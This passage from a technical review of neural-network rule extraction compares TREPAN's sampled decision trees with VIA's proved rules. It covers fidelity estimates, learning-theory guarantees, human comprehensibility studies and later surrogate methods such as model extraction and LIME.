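Craven concludes that TREPAN's trees are generally as comprehensible as those of the other two learners. TREPAN's trees have fewer references than C4.5's on three tasks and more on three. The worst case is the promoter task, where TREPAN's trees have 15 times as many references as C4.5's and are 2.4 points more accurate, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

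The promoter trees were much shorter in Craven and Shavlik's conference paper, which used smaller samples and a simpler search. They had 9.2 tests and 23.8 references, with 85.7% fidelity and 87.6% accuracy. In the thesis, fidelity was 3.4 points higher but accuracy was no better, and the average test grew from under three conditions to nine. Fidelity and the number of references were also higher in the thesis on the three other tasks that both texts cover.

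Several settings changed between the two versions, so these figures can't show which change made the tests longer. The beam search may be one cause, because when Craven replaced it with hill climbing in ID2-of-3+, the trees had fewer references on all six tasks. Accuracy changed significantly on only one task, telephone faults, where it rose from 60.4% to 62.4%. The larger samples may also contribute, because much smaller improvements can pass a χ² test with 10,000 inputs than with 1,000.

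### Two networks built by others

Andreas Weigend and colleagues trained a network to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, and wanted to know what it had learned. Its 69 features included interest rates, stock indices and currency futures, but the training method pruned weights, and the finished network used only 20 of the features. The network predicted how far the rate would move. Craven used TREPAN to extract a simpler description of when the network predicted a rise and when it predicted a fall.

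The test period was 216 trading days:

| Method | Days right | Accuracy | Tests in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction as the day before | 114 | 52.8% | – |
| C4.5 | 114 | 52.8% | 103 |
| ID2-of-3+ | 128 | 59.3% | 78 |
| TREPAN | 131 | 60.6% | 5 |
| Network | 133 | 61.6% | – |

None of the differences in accuracy is significant at the 5% level. For TREPAN against C4.5, the *p*-value is 0.09. *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, an article on the same experiment, describes TREPAN's tree as equal to the network in accuracy. The two differ by two days out of 216, which is no evidence of a difference, and neither is the three-day gap between TREPAN and ID2-of-3+. The clearest difference is in size, with 14 feature references in TREPAN's tree and 303 in the one from ID2-of-3+.

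Craven also gave the baselines only the 20 features that the network used, to test whether TREPAN had just benefited from that selection. C4.5 improved to 54.6%, but ID2-of-3+ fell to 57.4%.

The tree's fidelity was only about 80%, and the tests after the first added almost nothing to it. Craven's explanation is that most of the network's predictions are close to zero, so tiny changes in the input flip them between "up" and "down", and no small tree can reproduce every flip. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. The tree and the network disagreed on about 43 days, and the network was right on only two more of those days than the tree.

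Craven also simulated trading on the predictions. The tree's profits followed the network's closely, while the best of the other trees earned about ten percentage points less. This result supports the explanation less strongly, because the simulation weights each day by how far the rate moved, not by how strongly the network predicted a move.

The other borrowed network allowed a more direct test. Robert Crites and Andrew Barto had trained it to control four elevator cars in a simulated ten-storey building, and it outperformed the best hand-designed methods. In each situation, the network estimates the long-run value of stopping at the next floor and of continuing past it, and the car takes the action with the higher value.

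Craven recorded 16,623 of the network's decisions during 30 simulated hours in which all passengers were going down. TREPAN turned them into a tree with four tests and 14 references. The tree agreed with the network on 89.4% of new decisions under the same traffic, and on 90.8% and 91.9% under two traffic patterns that included passengers going up.

He then plotted the network's two values for a sample of situations. Where the tree and the network disagreed, the values were nearly equal, so either action would have done about as well by the network's estimate. The tree almost always chose the better action when one was clearly better. He suggests adding a third class, "either", for problems like this.

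The 90% agreement has two limitations. Four of the tree's five leaves are labeled "continue", and Craven doesn't report how often the network continues, so always answering "continue" might score well. The network also controlled the cars in all the test runs. If the tree controlled them, its different choices could lead to situations that rarely arise under the network's control, where nobody has measured the agreement.

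### Removing one part at a time

Craven removed or simplified parts of TREPAN one at a time to find out which ones matter. He grew trees of up to 31 tests with each version on the six classification tasks and measured fidelity after every added test.

| Change | Fidelity fell | Little or no difference | Fidelity rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature tests only | most tasks, above all promoters | the rest | – |
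| No refitting of feature distributions within the tree | – | all six | – |
| Artificial inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space | heart disease, word stress, telephone faults | the other three | – |
| No artificial inputs | heart disease, word stress, promoters | protein coding, voting | telephone faults |
| Growth one level at a time | – | all six | – |

The m-of-n tests made the most difference on promoters, where a tree with one such test had higher fidelity than much larger trees of single-feature tests. Craven points out that tree size here means the number of tests, and that one m-of-n test can be as long as a whole tree. The promoter networks give weight to many of the 57 positions in the DNA, so any faithful description has to include many of them.

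Two of TREPAN's more elaborate parts had no visible effect. One is choosing the most promising leaf to split. Trees grown a full level at a time were just as faithful, so this choice only gave finer control over tree size. The other is refitting the feature distributions deeper in the tree. Craven suggests that either the refitted distributions were no closer to the real data or closer distributions don't help, but the telephone task is evidence against the second explanation.

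Artificial inputs helped most where real examples were scarce. In the heart disease task, a tree grown without them soon ran out of patient records, and its fidelity to the network often fell as it grew. In the protein-coding task, each training set had 15,000 sequences. TREPAN requires 10,000 inputs at a node, so it needed no artificial ones at the root.

### Why extra queries did harm on the telephone task

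On telephone faults, TREPAN reached a fidelity of 89.3%. When it queried the ensemble only on the training examples, without artificial inputs, its fidelity rose above 95%, cutting its disagreement with the ensemble by more than half.

The problem came from TREPAN's queries. Many features in this task depend on one another, but TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so many of its artificial telephone lines had combinations of values that no real line has.

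Impossible inputs can quickly make up much of a sample. Suppose, for illustration, that two measurements on a line are always both high or both low, each half of the time. If TREPAN draws them separately, half of the artificial lines will have one high and one low value, which is impossible in a real line. The training set had about 2,200 real lines, so about 7,800 of the 10,000 inputs at the root were artificial, and about 3,900 of those would be impossible. With two such pairs of measurements, three quarters of the artificial lines would be impossible, or about 5,850 of the 10,000 inputs.

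TREPAN then chooses the test that best separates the classes in this sample. If the ensemble's outputs follow a different pattern on impossible lines than on real ones, that test may separate the classes poorly on real lines. Tests that sort only impossible lines use up some of the tree's limited number of tests without raising the fidelity score, which counts only real lines.

Fidelity on this task fell sharply when TREPAN drew its inputs evenly from the whole space, a method that ignores even how common each value is. Across the three versions, fidelity was higher when the inputs more closely resembled real lines.

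The refitted distributions should have captured some of the dependencies but didn't solve the problem. Craven proposes building known dependencies into the sampler, for example with a Bayesian network, a model that records which features depend on which. A simpler precaution is to extract one tree with artificial inputs and one without, and compare their fidelity on real examples that weren't used to extract either tree.

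### Can people read the trees?

Craven's thesis prints one typical tree for each task except telephone faults, whose data were proprietary. The heart disease tree is easy to follow. Its first test lists ten conditions, such as a normal exercise test and no exercise-induced chest pain, and the tree classifies a patient who meets at least four of them as healthy. It classifies the remaining patients using six single-feature tests.

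The tree for protein coding is smaller, with two tests, but much harder to understand. Each of its 64 features records whether a particular codon, a three-letter "word" of DNA, occurs in the sequence when the letters are read in threes. The first test requires at least 11 of 13 conditions to hold, and the second requires at least 14 of 28. The tree classifies a sequence as coding if it passes the first test and fails the second.

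A person can apply this tree to a sequence by checking at most 41 conditions and counting how many are met, but it is harder to understand which sequences the tree puts in each class. The 14-of-28 test alone is equivalent to C(28, 14) = 40,116,600 different "and" conditions, each with 14 parts, any one of which is enough to pass. Writing the whole coding class as "and" rules would take about 2.9 billion rules, because each of the 78 ways of meeting 11 of the 13 conditions must be combined with each of the 37,442,160 ways of failing 15 of the 28.

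*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) measures the complexity of an m-of-n rule by its length when written out in this way, which is *m* × C(*n*, *m*). The 14-of-28 test scores about 562 million, and no other m-of-n test on 28 conditions scores higher. The same test scores 28 on Craven's measure.

Neither number is quite fair, since nobody would read the test by writing it out, but it is harder to take in than 28 separate facts. Odense and d'Avila Garcez also note that an m-of-n rule is a simple perceptron whose weights are all the same size. On this view, TREPAN replaced a network that had 2,641 weights and biases with two threshold units that have 41 equally strong connections. The result is much simpler, but it still works by adding up evidence, which is what made the network hard to read.

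Equal weights can also hide what a domain expert most wants to know. Three of the 13 conditions in the first test are the absence of *tag*, *taa* and *tga*, the codons that tell a cell to stop building a protein. A biologist would normally conclude from a single stop codon in the middle of a sequence that the sequence is noncoding. The tree allows two of the 13 conditions to fail, so a sequence with two different stop codons can still count as coding. A reader can't tell from the tree alone whether the network gives stop codons so little weight, or whether TREPAN lost the distinction because an m-of-n test weights all its conditions equally.

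The exchange-rate tree is hard to read for a different reason. One of its conditions is that "Dem_future[5]" exceeds −1.38, and the thesis describes this feature only as a function of Deutsche Mark futures. The first test also lists both "below 0.39" and "below 0.16" for the same measure of the Swiss franc, so a value below 0.16 counts twice. Craven writes that TREPAN excludes such pairs, but this one appears in the tree.

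Later experiments with readers partly support counting tests. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 people 98 questions about classification trees. The number of leaves in a tree had a 0.97 correlation with how difficult people rated it. A tree with two branches per test always has one more leaf than it has tests, so Craven's first measure would do equally well for such trees.

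But the trees in that study had 3 to 11 leaves and ordinary tests on one feature at a time, while the average for TREPAN's trees ranges from 10 to about 27 leaves. Judged by its three leaves, the protein-coding tree would be among the easiest in the study.

Piltaver and colleagues found that the depth of the leaf a reader had to reach mattered even more than the number of leaves. A large tree can therefore be easy to use if most cases end near the top, as in the heart disease tree, where the first test alone classifies many patients. Experience also mattered. When asked to discover something new from a tree, students answered 64% of the questions correctly, compared with 89% for the most successful group.

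A more demanding test of comprehension is whether a tree helps people predict the network. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained small networks to classify mushrooms and wines by six features, and described each network with a decision tree of two or three levels and with a list of weights. The 340 participants saw one or both descriptions and predicted how the network would classify each case. The researchers chose the cases so that the descriptions agreed with the network on 90% of them, a fidelity close to that of several TREPAN trees.

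Anyone who followed the tree without error would have scored 90%. With the tree in front of them, participants scored 78.7% on mushrooms and 74.8% on wines, so their mistakes in using the tree lowered their scores at least as much as the tree's errors did. When they worked from memory, they scored 63.9% on both. These were also the more attentive volunteers, since another 300 people had failed a screening test on how to read the descriptions.

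Participants found it harder still to change the network's answer by changing one feature. For wines, they succeeded in 26.8% of cases with trees and 43.6% with weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found weights more helpful for wines, where the features act more or less independently, and trees more helpful for mushrooms, where the features interact. An m-of-n test resembles both, because it adds up evidence like a list of weights but compares the total with a threshold like a rule.

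Experiments comparing other formats have had different winners. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared decision tables, binary trees, "and" rules and rules with weighted sums. Readers were faster, more accurate and more confident with tables, but they were all business students who had never used any of the formats. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites one study in which trees beat tables and another in which structured text beat both, and warns that lists of more than about ten rules can be surprisingly daunting.

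The closest thing to an m-of-n test in these experiments is a point score, in which each condition earns points towards a threshold. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), finance and risk professionals chose point scores in 29% of their assessments and a plain directional rule in 57%, while AI researchers chose point scores in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. Both groups judged the same loan and fraud models, so whether a point score counts as readable may depend on the reader.

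Participants in that study answered 92–100% of the comprehension questions correctly, whatever the format. But the questions only asked how a given condition affects the prediction. A reader of the 14-of-28 test could answer them just as easily without knowing which sequences pass it, because each condition that holds brings the count one closer to 14.

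## Agreement on samples compared with proved rules

To help readers judge how far to trust the extracted rules, a TREPAN tree comes with a fidelity figure, while each VIA rule comes with a proof. The difference shows even in a network with no hidden layer that outputs class 1 when 4*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 3 is above zero. Its inputs lie between 0 and 1. Growing boxes from two seeds gave two rules for class 1, "*x*₁ ≥ 0.4 and *x*₂ ≥ 0.4" and "*x*₁ ≥ 0.8", which together cover 44% of the input square.

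A tree for the same network might put an input in class 1 if *x*₁ is at least 0.25 and in class 0 otherwise. If all inputs are equally likely, the tree's fidelity is 78.1%, the highest possible for a tree with one single-feature test.

| Input | Network | Rules | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | class 1 | class 1 | class 1 |
| (0.5, 0.35) | class 1 | no rule applies | class 1 |
| (0.3, 0.2) | class 0 | no rule applies | class 1 |

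The tree gives an answer for every input, but it doesn't show that its answer for (0.5, 0.35) is correct and its answer for (0.3, 0.2) is wrong. Measuring fidelity for each leaf gives more detail (83.3% for the class 1 leaf and 62.5% for the other), but each figure is still an average. The rules are right wherever they apply, but they don't cover 56% of inputs, and for those a user has to run the network.

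Coverage guarantees a minimum fidelity. The two rules cover 44% of inputs, so if someone guesses a class for every other input, the result still agrees with the network on at least 44% of inputs. A tree can have high fidelity without any coverage, however. Neither leaf of this tree is a valid rule, so the tree has no region where its answer is certain.

A published fidelity figure is also an estimate. For heart disease, Craven's figure of 96.0% means about 12 disagreements among 303 patients. Treating those patients as one random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 93% to 98%.

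### What each method needs from the network

TREPAN assumes only that a model's inputs are lists of feature values and that its outputs are classes or can be turned into classes. Someone who can only send inputs to a network and receive answers can still use TREPAN.

VIA needs every weight and bias in the network. It also needs the transfer functions to be continuous and monotonic, so that a range of activations corresponds to a single range of net inputs. With a bell-shaped transfer function, a low activation can come from either a very low or a very high net input. The possible net inputs then form two separate ranges, and one linear program cannot represent both without including the gap between them.

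These requirements were mild for the time. Craven called VIA perhaps the most general of the earlier methods because it handles both discrete and real-valued features and needs no special training procedure.

Surveys such as Zhou's *Rule Extraction* (2004) have grouped VIA with TREPAN as a pedagogical method, although VIA needs the network's weights. Lal and Mithal describe pedagogical methods as treating the network as a black box and sampling points from it. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) states that pedagogical methods do not analyse the weights, but lists VIA among them.

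VIA's rules are "pedagogical" in form, but VIA does not treat the network as a "black box" when it proves them. In the early 1990s the form was more noticeable, because most other methods turned each unit into separate rules. Thrun distinguished VIA from those methods by saying that it analyses networks "as a whole".

El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, classify VIA as eclectic instead. They define eclectic methods as those that examine a network's units but extract rules from inputs to outputs, which describes VIA accurately. They also mark VIA as specific to neural networks, while TREPAN works with any model. Their label is better for telling users what access a method needs.

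Zhou's list shows that these labels are unstable. It classifies VIA as pedagogical but Craven and Shavlik's 1994 method as eclectic, although that method relies on subset queries and VIA is one way to answer them.

### What a unanimous leaf establishes

The TREPAN leaves that come closest to a VIA rule are those where the network put every sampled input in the same class. Some others are leaves only because the tree reached its size limit.

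Suppose that a share *p* of the inputs at a leaf are exceptions, meaning that the network puts them in another class. The chance that *n* independent draws miss all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To keep this chance at or below α when the exceptions make up a share ε, the sample must satisfy:

*n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − ε)

TREPAN instead uses *n* = *z*²(1 − ε)/ε, which comes from an approximation based on the normal distribution. The two calculations give different sample sizes:

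| α | ε | TREPAN's formula | Exact calculation | True risk with TREPAN's sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 52 | 59 | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 268 | 299 | 6.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 103 | 90 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 536 | 459 | 0.5% |

TREPAN's samples are slightly too small at the 5% level used in the conference paper and larger than necessary at the 1% level used in the thesis. When ε is small, the formula gives a sample size of about *z*²/ε, and the exact calculation gives about ln(1/α)/ε. At 5%, *z*² is 2.71 and ln(1/α) is 3.00, while at 1% they are 5.41 and 4.61. The two sizes are equal when α is about 3%.

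The error made no practical difference in the thesis's classification experiments, where Craven used at least 10,000 inputs per node. The number of exceptions that a unanimous sample can miss matters more. If exceptions fill 1% of a leaf, 52 queries miss them all 59% of the time. Even 10,000 queries have a 37% chance of missing an exception with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

If the network gives the same answer for 10,000 inputs sampled at a leaf, one can be 95% confident that it would answer differently for less than 0.03% of the inputs that reach that leaf. That is strong evidence for most purposes, but a finite sample from a continuous range of inputs cannot rule out exceptions entirely, whereas a VIA proof can.

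The confidence level also applies to each leaf separately. A tree with 31 tests has 32 leaves. If each leaf had slightly more exceptions than the user tolerates and a 1% chance of passing the statistical test, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 27%.

### When the inputs change

All these figures assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. If they don't, a simple bound limits the damage. A tree's disagreement with the network is the total probability of the inputs on which the two differ. If no input becomes more than *k* times as common as before, this total can grow by at most a factor of *k*:

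new disagreement ≤ *k* × old disagreement

Suppose a tree disagrees with the network on 4% of patients. If one type of patient becomes five times as common, the disagreement could rise as high as 20%, which would happen if all the disagreements were about that type. If patients appear who had no chance of appearing before, the 4% figure puts no bound on the disagreement.

The fidelity of the small tree above drops from 78.1% to zero if all new inputs have *x*₁ between 0.25 and 0.5 and *x*₂ below 0.25. The network puts all of these inputs in class 0, and the tree puts them all in class 1.

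Both VIA rules remain true under this change, because their proofs don't depend on the input distribution. But neither rule covers any of the new inputs, so coverage falls from 44% to zero. A user would at least notice that no rule applies, whereas the tree would still give answers.

The difference is greatest when an attacker chooses the inputs. An exception with a probability of 1 in 10,000 hardly affects a fidelity figure, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. A proved region contains no exceptions, so the attacker would have to search the uncovered part of the space, which was still 15.6% for the robot arm after 10,000 rules. A cautious operator could therefore accept the network's answer automatically only when a proved rule applies, and send all other cases for a separate check.

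### Guarantees from learning theory

Fidelity on held-back examples can be measured only after a tree has been extracted. Craven also wanted to know in advance how much computation a given fidelity would require. Since TREPAN treats extraction as a learning problem, he turned to the mathematical theory of learning.

The standard model is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives random inputs from a distribution *D*, with the value of an unknown function *f* on each, and returns a description *h*. The error of *h* is the probability that it differs from *f* on an input from *D*. An algorithm PAC-learns a class of functions if, for every *f* in the class, every *D*, and every ε and δ that the user chooses, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm is efficient if it runs in time polynomial in the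 number of features, the size of *f*, 1/ε and 1/δ. In rule extraction, *f* is the network's classification, so the error is one minus the fidelity.

Checking a single leaf is the simplest case. If someone fixes a description in advance, about ln(1/δ)/ε agreeing answers are enough to accept it. A learner, however, picks its description after seeing the answers. If it picks from *N* candidates, each bad candidate has its own small chance of fitting the sample, and the number of inputs that guarantees success rises to:

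(ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With ε and δ both at 0.05, checking one description takes 60 inputs, and choosing among all 3²⁰ "and" rules on 20 features takes 500. The required sample therefore grows slowly with the number of candidates. The hard part is the computation needed to find a candidate that fits.

Craven found no general result showing that decision trees are efficiently PAC learnable. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler proved in 1989 that trees of limited rank over true-or-false features are. A leaf has rank 0. If a node's two subtrees have equal rank, the node's rank is one higher; otherwise it is the higher of the two. A chain of tests, each with a leaf on one side, therefore has rank 1 whatever its length, while a complete tree with five levels of tests has rank 5. The running time grows exponentially with the rank, and nobody knows beforehand what rank a trained network requires.

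Queries remove the limit on rank. Bshouty's 1993 algorithm exactly identifies any decision tree over true-or-false features, using membership queries and equivalence queries. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete description, and the oracle either confirms it or returns an input for which the description is wrong.

Random testing can stand in for an equivalence query, which a network can't answer just by classifying one input. The program draws inputs from *D*, compares the proposed description with the network on each, and treats any disagreement as the counterexample. To keep the total risk below δ over many proposals, it can allow the *i*th check a risk of δ/2ⁱ. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the first check needs 72 inputs and the tenth needs 194.

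This substitution weakens the guarantee from exact identification to PAC learning. Craven describes the result as learning by membership queries alone, but the random inputs still have to come from *D*, because membership queries only supply their classes.

In 1996, Kearns and Mansour showed that slightly modified versions of C4.5 and CART can reach any accuracy if, for every distribution of inputs, some available test predicts the class a little better than chance. Tests on single features don't meet this condition for the class "exactly one of *a* and *b*", because neither feature alone predicts the class better than chance when all four combinations are equally likely.

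With m-of-n tests the same class satisfies it. Four such tests each give the wrong class for only one combination of *a* and *b*:

| Test for class 1 | The combination it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| 1-of-{*a*, *b*} | both true |
| 1-of-{not *a*, not *b*} | both false |
| 2-of-{*a*, not *b*} | only *b* true |
| 2-of-{not *a*, *b*} | only *a* true |

Whatever the distribution, at least one combination has a probability of 25% or less, so one of these tests is right at least 75% of the time. Craven writes that the analysis also applies to TREPAN, but the analysis doesn't show that the tree will stay small or that TREPAN will find it efficiently.

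He considers agnostic PAC learning a better fit for rule extraction. Ordinary PAC learning assumes that *f* belongs to a known class, whereas a trained network may not match any small tree. An agnostic learner only has to come close to the best description of the permitted kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, its result must satisfy:

error(*h*) ≤ (lowest possible error in the permitted class) + ε

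For example, the permitted class might be all trees with at most five tests. If the best of them has a fidelity of 91% and ε is 0.02, the learner must return one with at least 89%. This suits a user of TREPAN, who wants the most faithful tree that is still small enough to read.

T2, an algorithm by Auer and colleagues, already offered this guarantee in 1995. It finds the tree with two levels of tests that makes the fewest errors on the sample. Two levels are often too few, and T2 was more accurate than C4.5 on only five of 15 problems. Versions for *d* levels take time O(*n*ᵈ*m*ᵈ⁻¹ log *m*) for *n* features and *m* examples. With 20 features and 10,000 examples, each extra level multiplies this bound by 200,000. TREPAN avoids this growth in running time by choosing one test at a time, so it lacks the guarantee.

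### Why an estimated distribution breaks the guarantees

A PAC guarantee requires the sample to come from the distribution on which the user will judge the result. TREPAN draws its artificial inputs from an estimate of that distribution, so even an algorithm with a PAC guarantee would lose the guarantee if it drew its inputs the same way.

The bound for changing inputs also applies here, with the artificial inputs as the old distribution and the real ones as the new. In the earlier example, two measurements are always both high or both low, each half the time. When TREPAN draws them separately, each real combination makes up a quarter of the artificial inputs, so *k* is 2. A tree that disagrees with the network on 5% of artificial inputs could therefore disagree on up to 10% of real ones.

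Each additional pair of this kind doubles *k*. With five independent pairs, *k* is 32 and the bound is 160%, which guarantees nothing. On the telephone task, where many features depend on one another, TREPAN's fidelity was higher without artificial inputs.

Real but unlabelled examples would restore the match. Where they are scarce, the theoretical guarantee no longer holds. A fidelity estimate from held-out real examples is still valid, though, because it doesn't depend on how TREPAN built the tree.

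Craven left open which model of learning best suits rule extraction, and under what assumptions TREPAN, or a modified version of it, would be guaranteed to learn efficiently.

### Hardness results and the state of the theory in 1998

According to Zhou, Mostefa Golea showed in 1996 that in many cases extracting rules from a trained network and learning rules directly from data are both NP-hard. Access to the trained network therefore doesn't remove the difficulty.

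Golea's result, as Diederich describes it, is about finding the smallest exact set of "and" rules. It is compatible with Bshouty's efficient algorithm, which doesn't have to find the shortest description.

Two years later, Golea and three other researchers reviewed the field in *The truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998). They extended the 1995 classification to other kinds of network and listed the main open research questions. One was the need for a consistent theoretical basis for what had been, until recently, "a disparate collection of empirical results". In his chapter on learnability, Craven assembles several theories and finds that none of them fully covers his own algorithm, which supports that judgement.

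### No experiment on a shared network

Neither Thrun nor Craven ran both methods on the same network, and it appears that no one has done so since. Thrun tested VIA on the robot arm and the MONK's problems. Craven compared TREPAN with C4.5, ID2-of-3+ and MofN-sws, his own decompositional method, which groups similar weights and turns the groups into m-of-n rules.

VIA's 84.4% for the robot arm is the share of all joint settings, by volume, for which it had proved an answer. TREPAN's 96.0% for heart disease is the share of real patients on whom a tree and a network agreed. These published figures can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different tasks and measure different things over different distributions.

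The MONK's networks would be a good place to start a direct comparison, because there are only 432 possible robots. A researcher could run each network on all of them and calculate the exact fidelity of TREPAN's tree and the exact coverage of VIA's rules. These outputs would also show which true rules VIA had failed to prove. For the robot arm, TREPAN could draw joint settings evenly from the whole space, so that its fidelity and VIA's coverage were measured over the same distribution.

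Even then, the better method would depend on what the user wants. Zhou separates two goals that earlier work had mixed together. If the user wants an accurate, readable classifier, the network is only a means to that end, and Zhou argues that fidelity should not count at all. Proving that a rule matches the network is then of little use, since the rule may reproduce one of the network's mistakes, and a tree that corrects the mistake is an improvement. If the user wants to know how the network behaves, Zhou drops accuracy as a criterion instead, and a tree that corrects the mistake describes the network incorrectly.

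## Query-based surrogate models after TREPAN, 2000 to 2026

TREPAN needs only a model's outputs, so researchers could apply the same idea to kinds of models that didn't exist in 1996. They now use the term "surrogate model" for a readable model fitted to another model's outputs. Later methods differ from TREPAN mainly in how they choose their queries and how much of the input space the surrogate must cover.

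### Simpler tests and more familiar features

Darren Dancey, David McLean and Zuhair Bandar published ExTree in 2004. It keeps TREPAN's queries but splits on one feature at a time. Single-feature splits avoid the sampling bias that m-of-n tests introduce and are faster to choose, but they probably lower fidelity where a network adds up weak evidence from many features. When Craven limited TREPAN to single-feature tests, fidelity fell on most of his tasks.

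Trepan Reloaded changes which features the tree prefers. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, expected readers to find general concepts easier than specialised ones. They therefore link the features to an ontology, a formal description of a domain that arranges its concepts from general to specific. The algorithm multiplies each feature's information gain by:

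log(number of subconcepts of the feature) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

In their loan example, the ontology has 13 concepts. Twelve count as subconcepts of "entity" and two as subconcepts of "loan applicant", which gives factors of 0.97 and 0.27. A test on "loan applicant" therefore needs about 3.6 times as much information gain as a test on "entity" to be chosen. A feature that is missing from the ontology gets a gain of zero, so the tree never uses it.

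Confalonieri and colleagues trained one network on heart disease data and one on loan applications. From each they extracted small, medium and large trees, with and without the ontology. Their 63 volunteers, who were students, friends and acquaintances, then answered questions about the trees:

| Task | TREPAN | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% correct, 43 seconds | 94% correct, 24 seconds |
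| Judge a statement about the tree | 78% correct, 28 seconds | 90% correct, 21 seconds |
| Find an action that would change the outcome | 49% correct, 117 seconds | 67% correct, 58 seconds |

Fidelity fell only slightly, from 92.75% to 92.64% for loans and from 89.25% to 88.17% for heart disease. The heart disease percentages are consistent with a test set of 93 patients, in which case the drop amounts to one patient.

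The study compares only six pairs of trees, however. In one pair, the small loan tree built with the ontology starts with gender, a general concept, and can't use credit history or education because the ontology doesn't include them. Readers may understand this tree faster, but they can't learn from it whether the network relies on credit history.

### Sampling from a fitted mixture

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) doesn't cite TREPAN, but its algorithm also grows a tree from a model's answers to artificial inputs. Its main advance is to model the inputs with a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training data. The mixture is a set of clusters, each with its own centre and spread for every feature. Features vary independently within a cluster, but the mixture as a whole can reflect that some values occur together.

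TREPAN draws each measurement's value separately, so if two measurements are always both high or both low, it produces many impossible inputs with one high and the other low. A mixture model with one cluster for each case avoids nearly all of them.

To draw an input for a given node, the algorithm first reduces the path to one interval per feature. It multiplies each cluster's weight by the chance that an input from that cluster falls inside all the intervals, then picks a cluster using these new weights. It then draws each feature from the cluster's bell curve, cut off at the ends of that feature's interval. Suppose two equally common clusters have their centres at (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the path requires *x*₁ to be above 0.5, the second cluster gets 99.9% of the weight, and nearly every input will have *x*₂ close to 0.8.

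| Step | TREPAN, thesis version | Bastani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model the inputs | each feature separately, refitted at a node if the data there differ significantly | one mixture, fitted once |
| Meet the tests on the path | satisfy m-of-n tests condition by condition, with some bias | draw exactly from the mixture within the intervals |
| Fill the sample at a node | training examples, topped up to 10,000 | new artificial inputs only, 1,000 in the diabetes experiment |
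| Choose a test | m-of-n, by information gain | single feature, by Gini impurity (another measure of how mixed the classes are) |
| Choose the next leaf | most disagreement with the network | largest gain from its best test |

The paper also proves that the extracted tree converges to the exact greedy tree, which the algorithm would build if it could calculate every probability instead of estimating it from a sample. For any ε and δ, there is a sample size per node at which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two trees agree on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. The proof assumes that the input density is continuous and bounded, that the inputs have a limited range, and that no two tests tie for best.

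Enough queries remove the sampling error, but not the exact greedy tree's own disagreement with the network. If that tree agrees with the network on 80% of inputs, more queries bring the extracted tree's fidelity towards 80%. The theorem gives no formula for the sample size, and it covers only agreement on inputs from the fitted mixture. If the mixture misrepresents real cases, the result doesn't apply to them.

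In practice the extra queries helped. Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with CART trees fitted to the model's answers on the training examples alone, and theirs were more faithful on all 12 problems in that comparison. For neural networks trained on breast cancer, dermatology and prostate cancer data, their trees scored 0.956, 0.997 and 0.842, against 0.949, 0.964 and 0.820 for CART. (These are F1 scores against the network's answers, where 1 is perfect agreement.)

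Despite these scores, the trees varied between extractions. The researchers extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and compared them in pairs. On average, 52% of the nodes matched when they sampled 2,000 inputs per node, and 67% matched when they sampled 20,000. Even with the larger sample, a third of the tests differed between extractions, so a reader shouldn't attach much meaning to any single test.

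A tree can still help people find what to check in the model. The diabetes tree rated some patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they also had an unrelated diagnosis, such as a nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. Bastani and colleagues then confirmed the effect in both the data and the original model. Their workshop paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), describes ten networks trained on the same kind of wine data. About half of the networks performed badly, and a test on chlorides near the top of the extracted tree identified them almost perfectly.

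### One input at a time

A tree for a whole model has to spread a limited number of tests over the entire input space. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a separate surrogate around each input that a user asks about. Their method is called LIME, short for "Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations". For a text classifier it works as follows:

1. Make thousands of copies of the text, each with a random selection of its words removed.
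2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of e^(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Select a small number of words, ten in many of the experiments, and fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs, with errors on heavily weighted copies counting more.

The resulting word weights are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of removing words.

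A very simple surrogate can describe how a complicated model behaves near a single input. For example, a network might compute "exactly one of *a* and *b*". Near the input with only *a* on, LIME gives *a* a positive weight, because removing it changes the answer from "yes" to "no", but near the input with both on, *a* gets a negative weight. Each explanation is right for its own input, while a single linear model fitted equally to all four inputs would give both features a weight of zero.

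LIME doesn't mark where its neighbourhood ends, so a user can't confidently apply an explanation to other inputs. Every new prediction needs its own queries, which took about ten minutes per image for a large vision network in 2016. A linear model may fit badly even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits the sampled copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the random sampling also adds statistical uncertainty to LIME's explanations.

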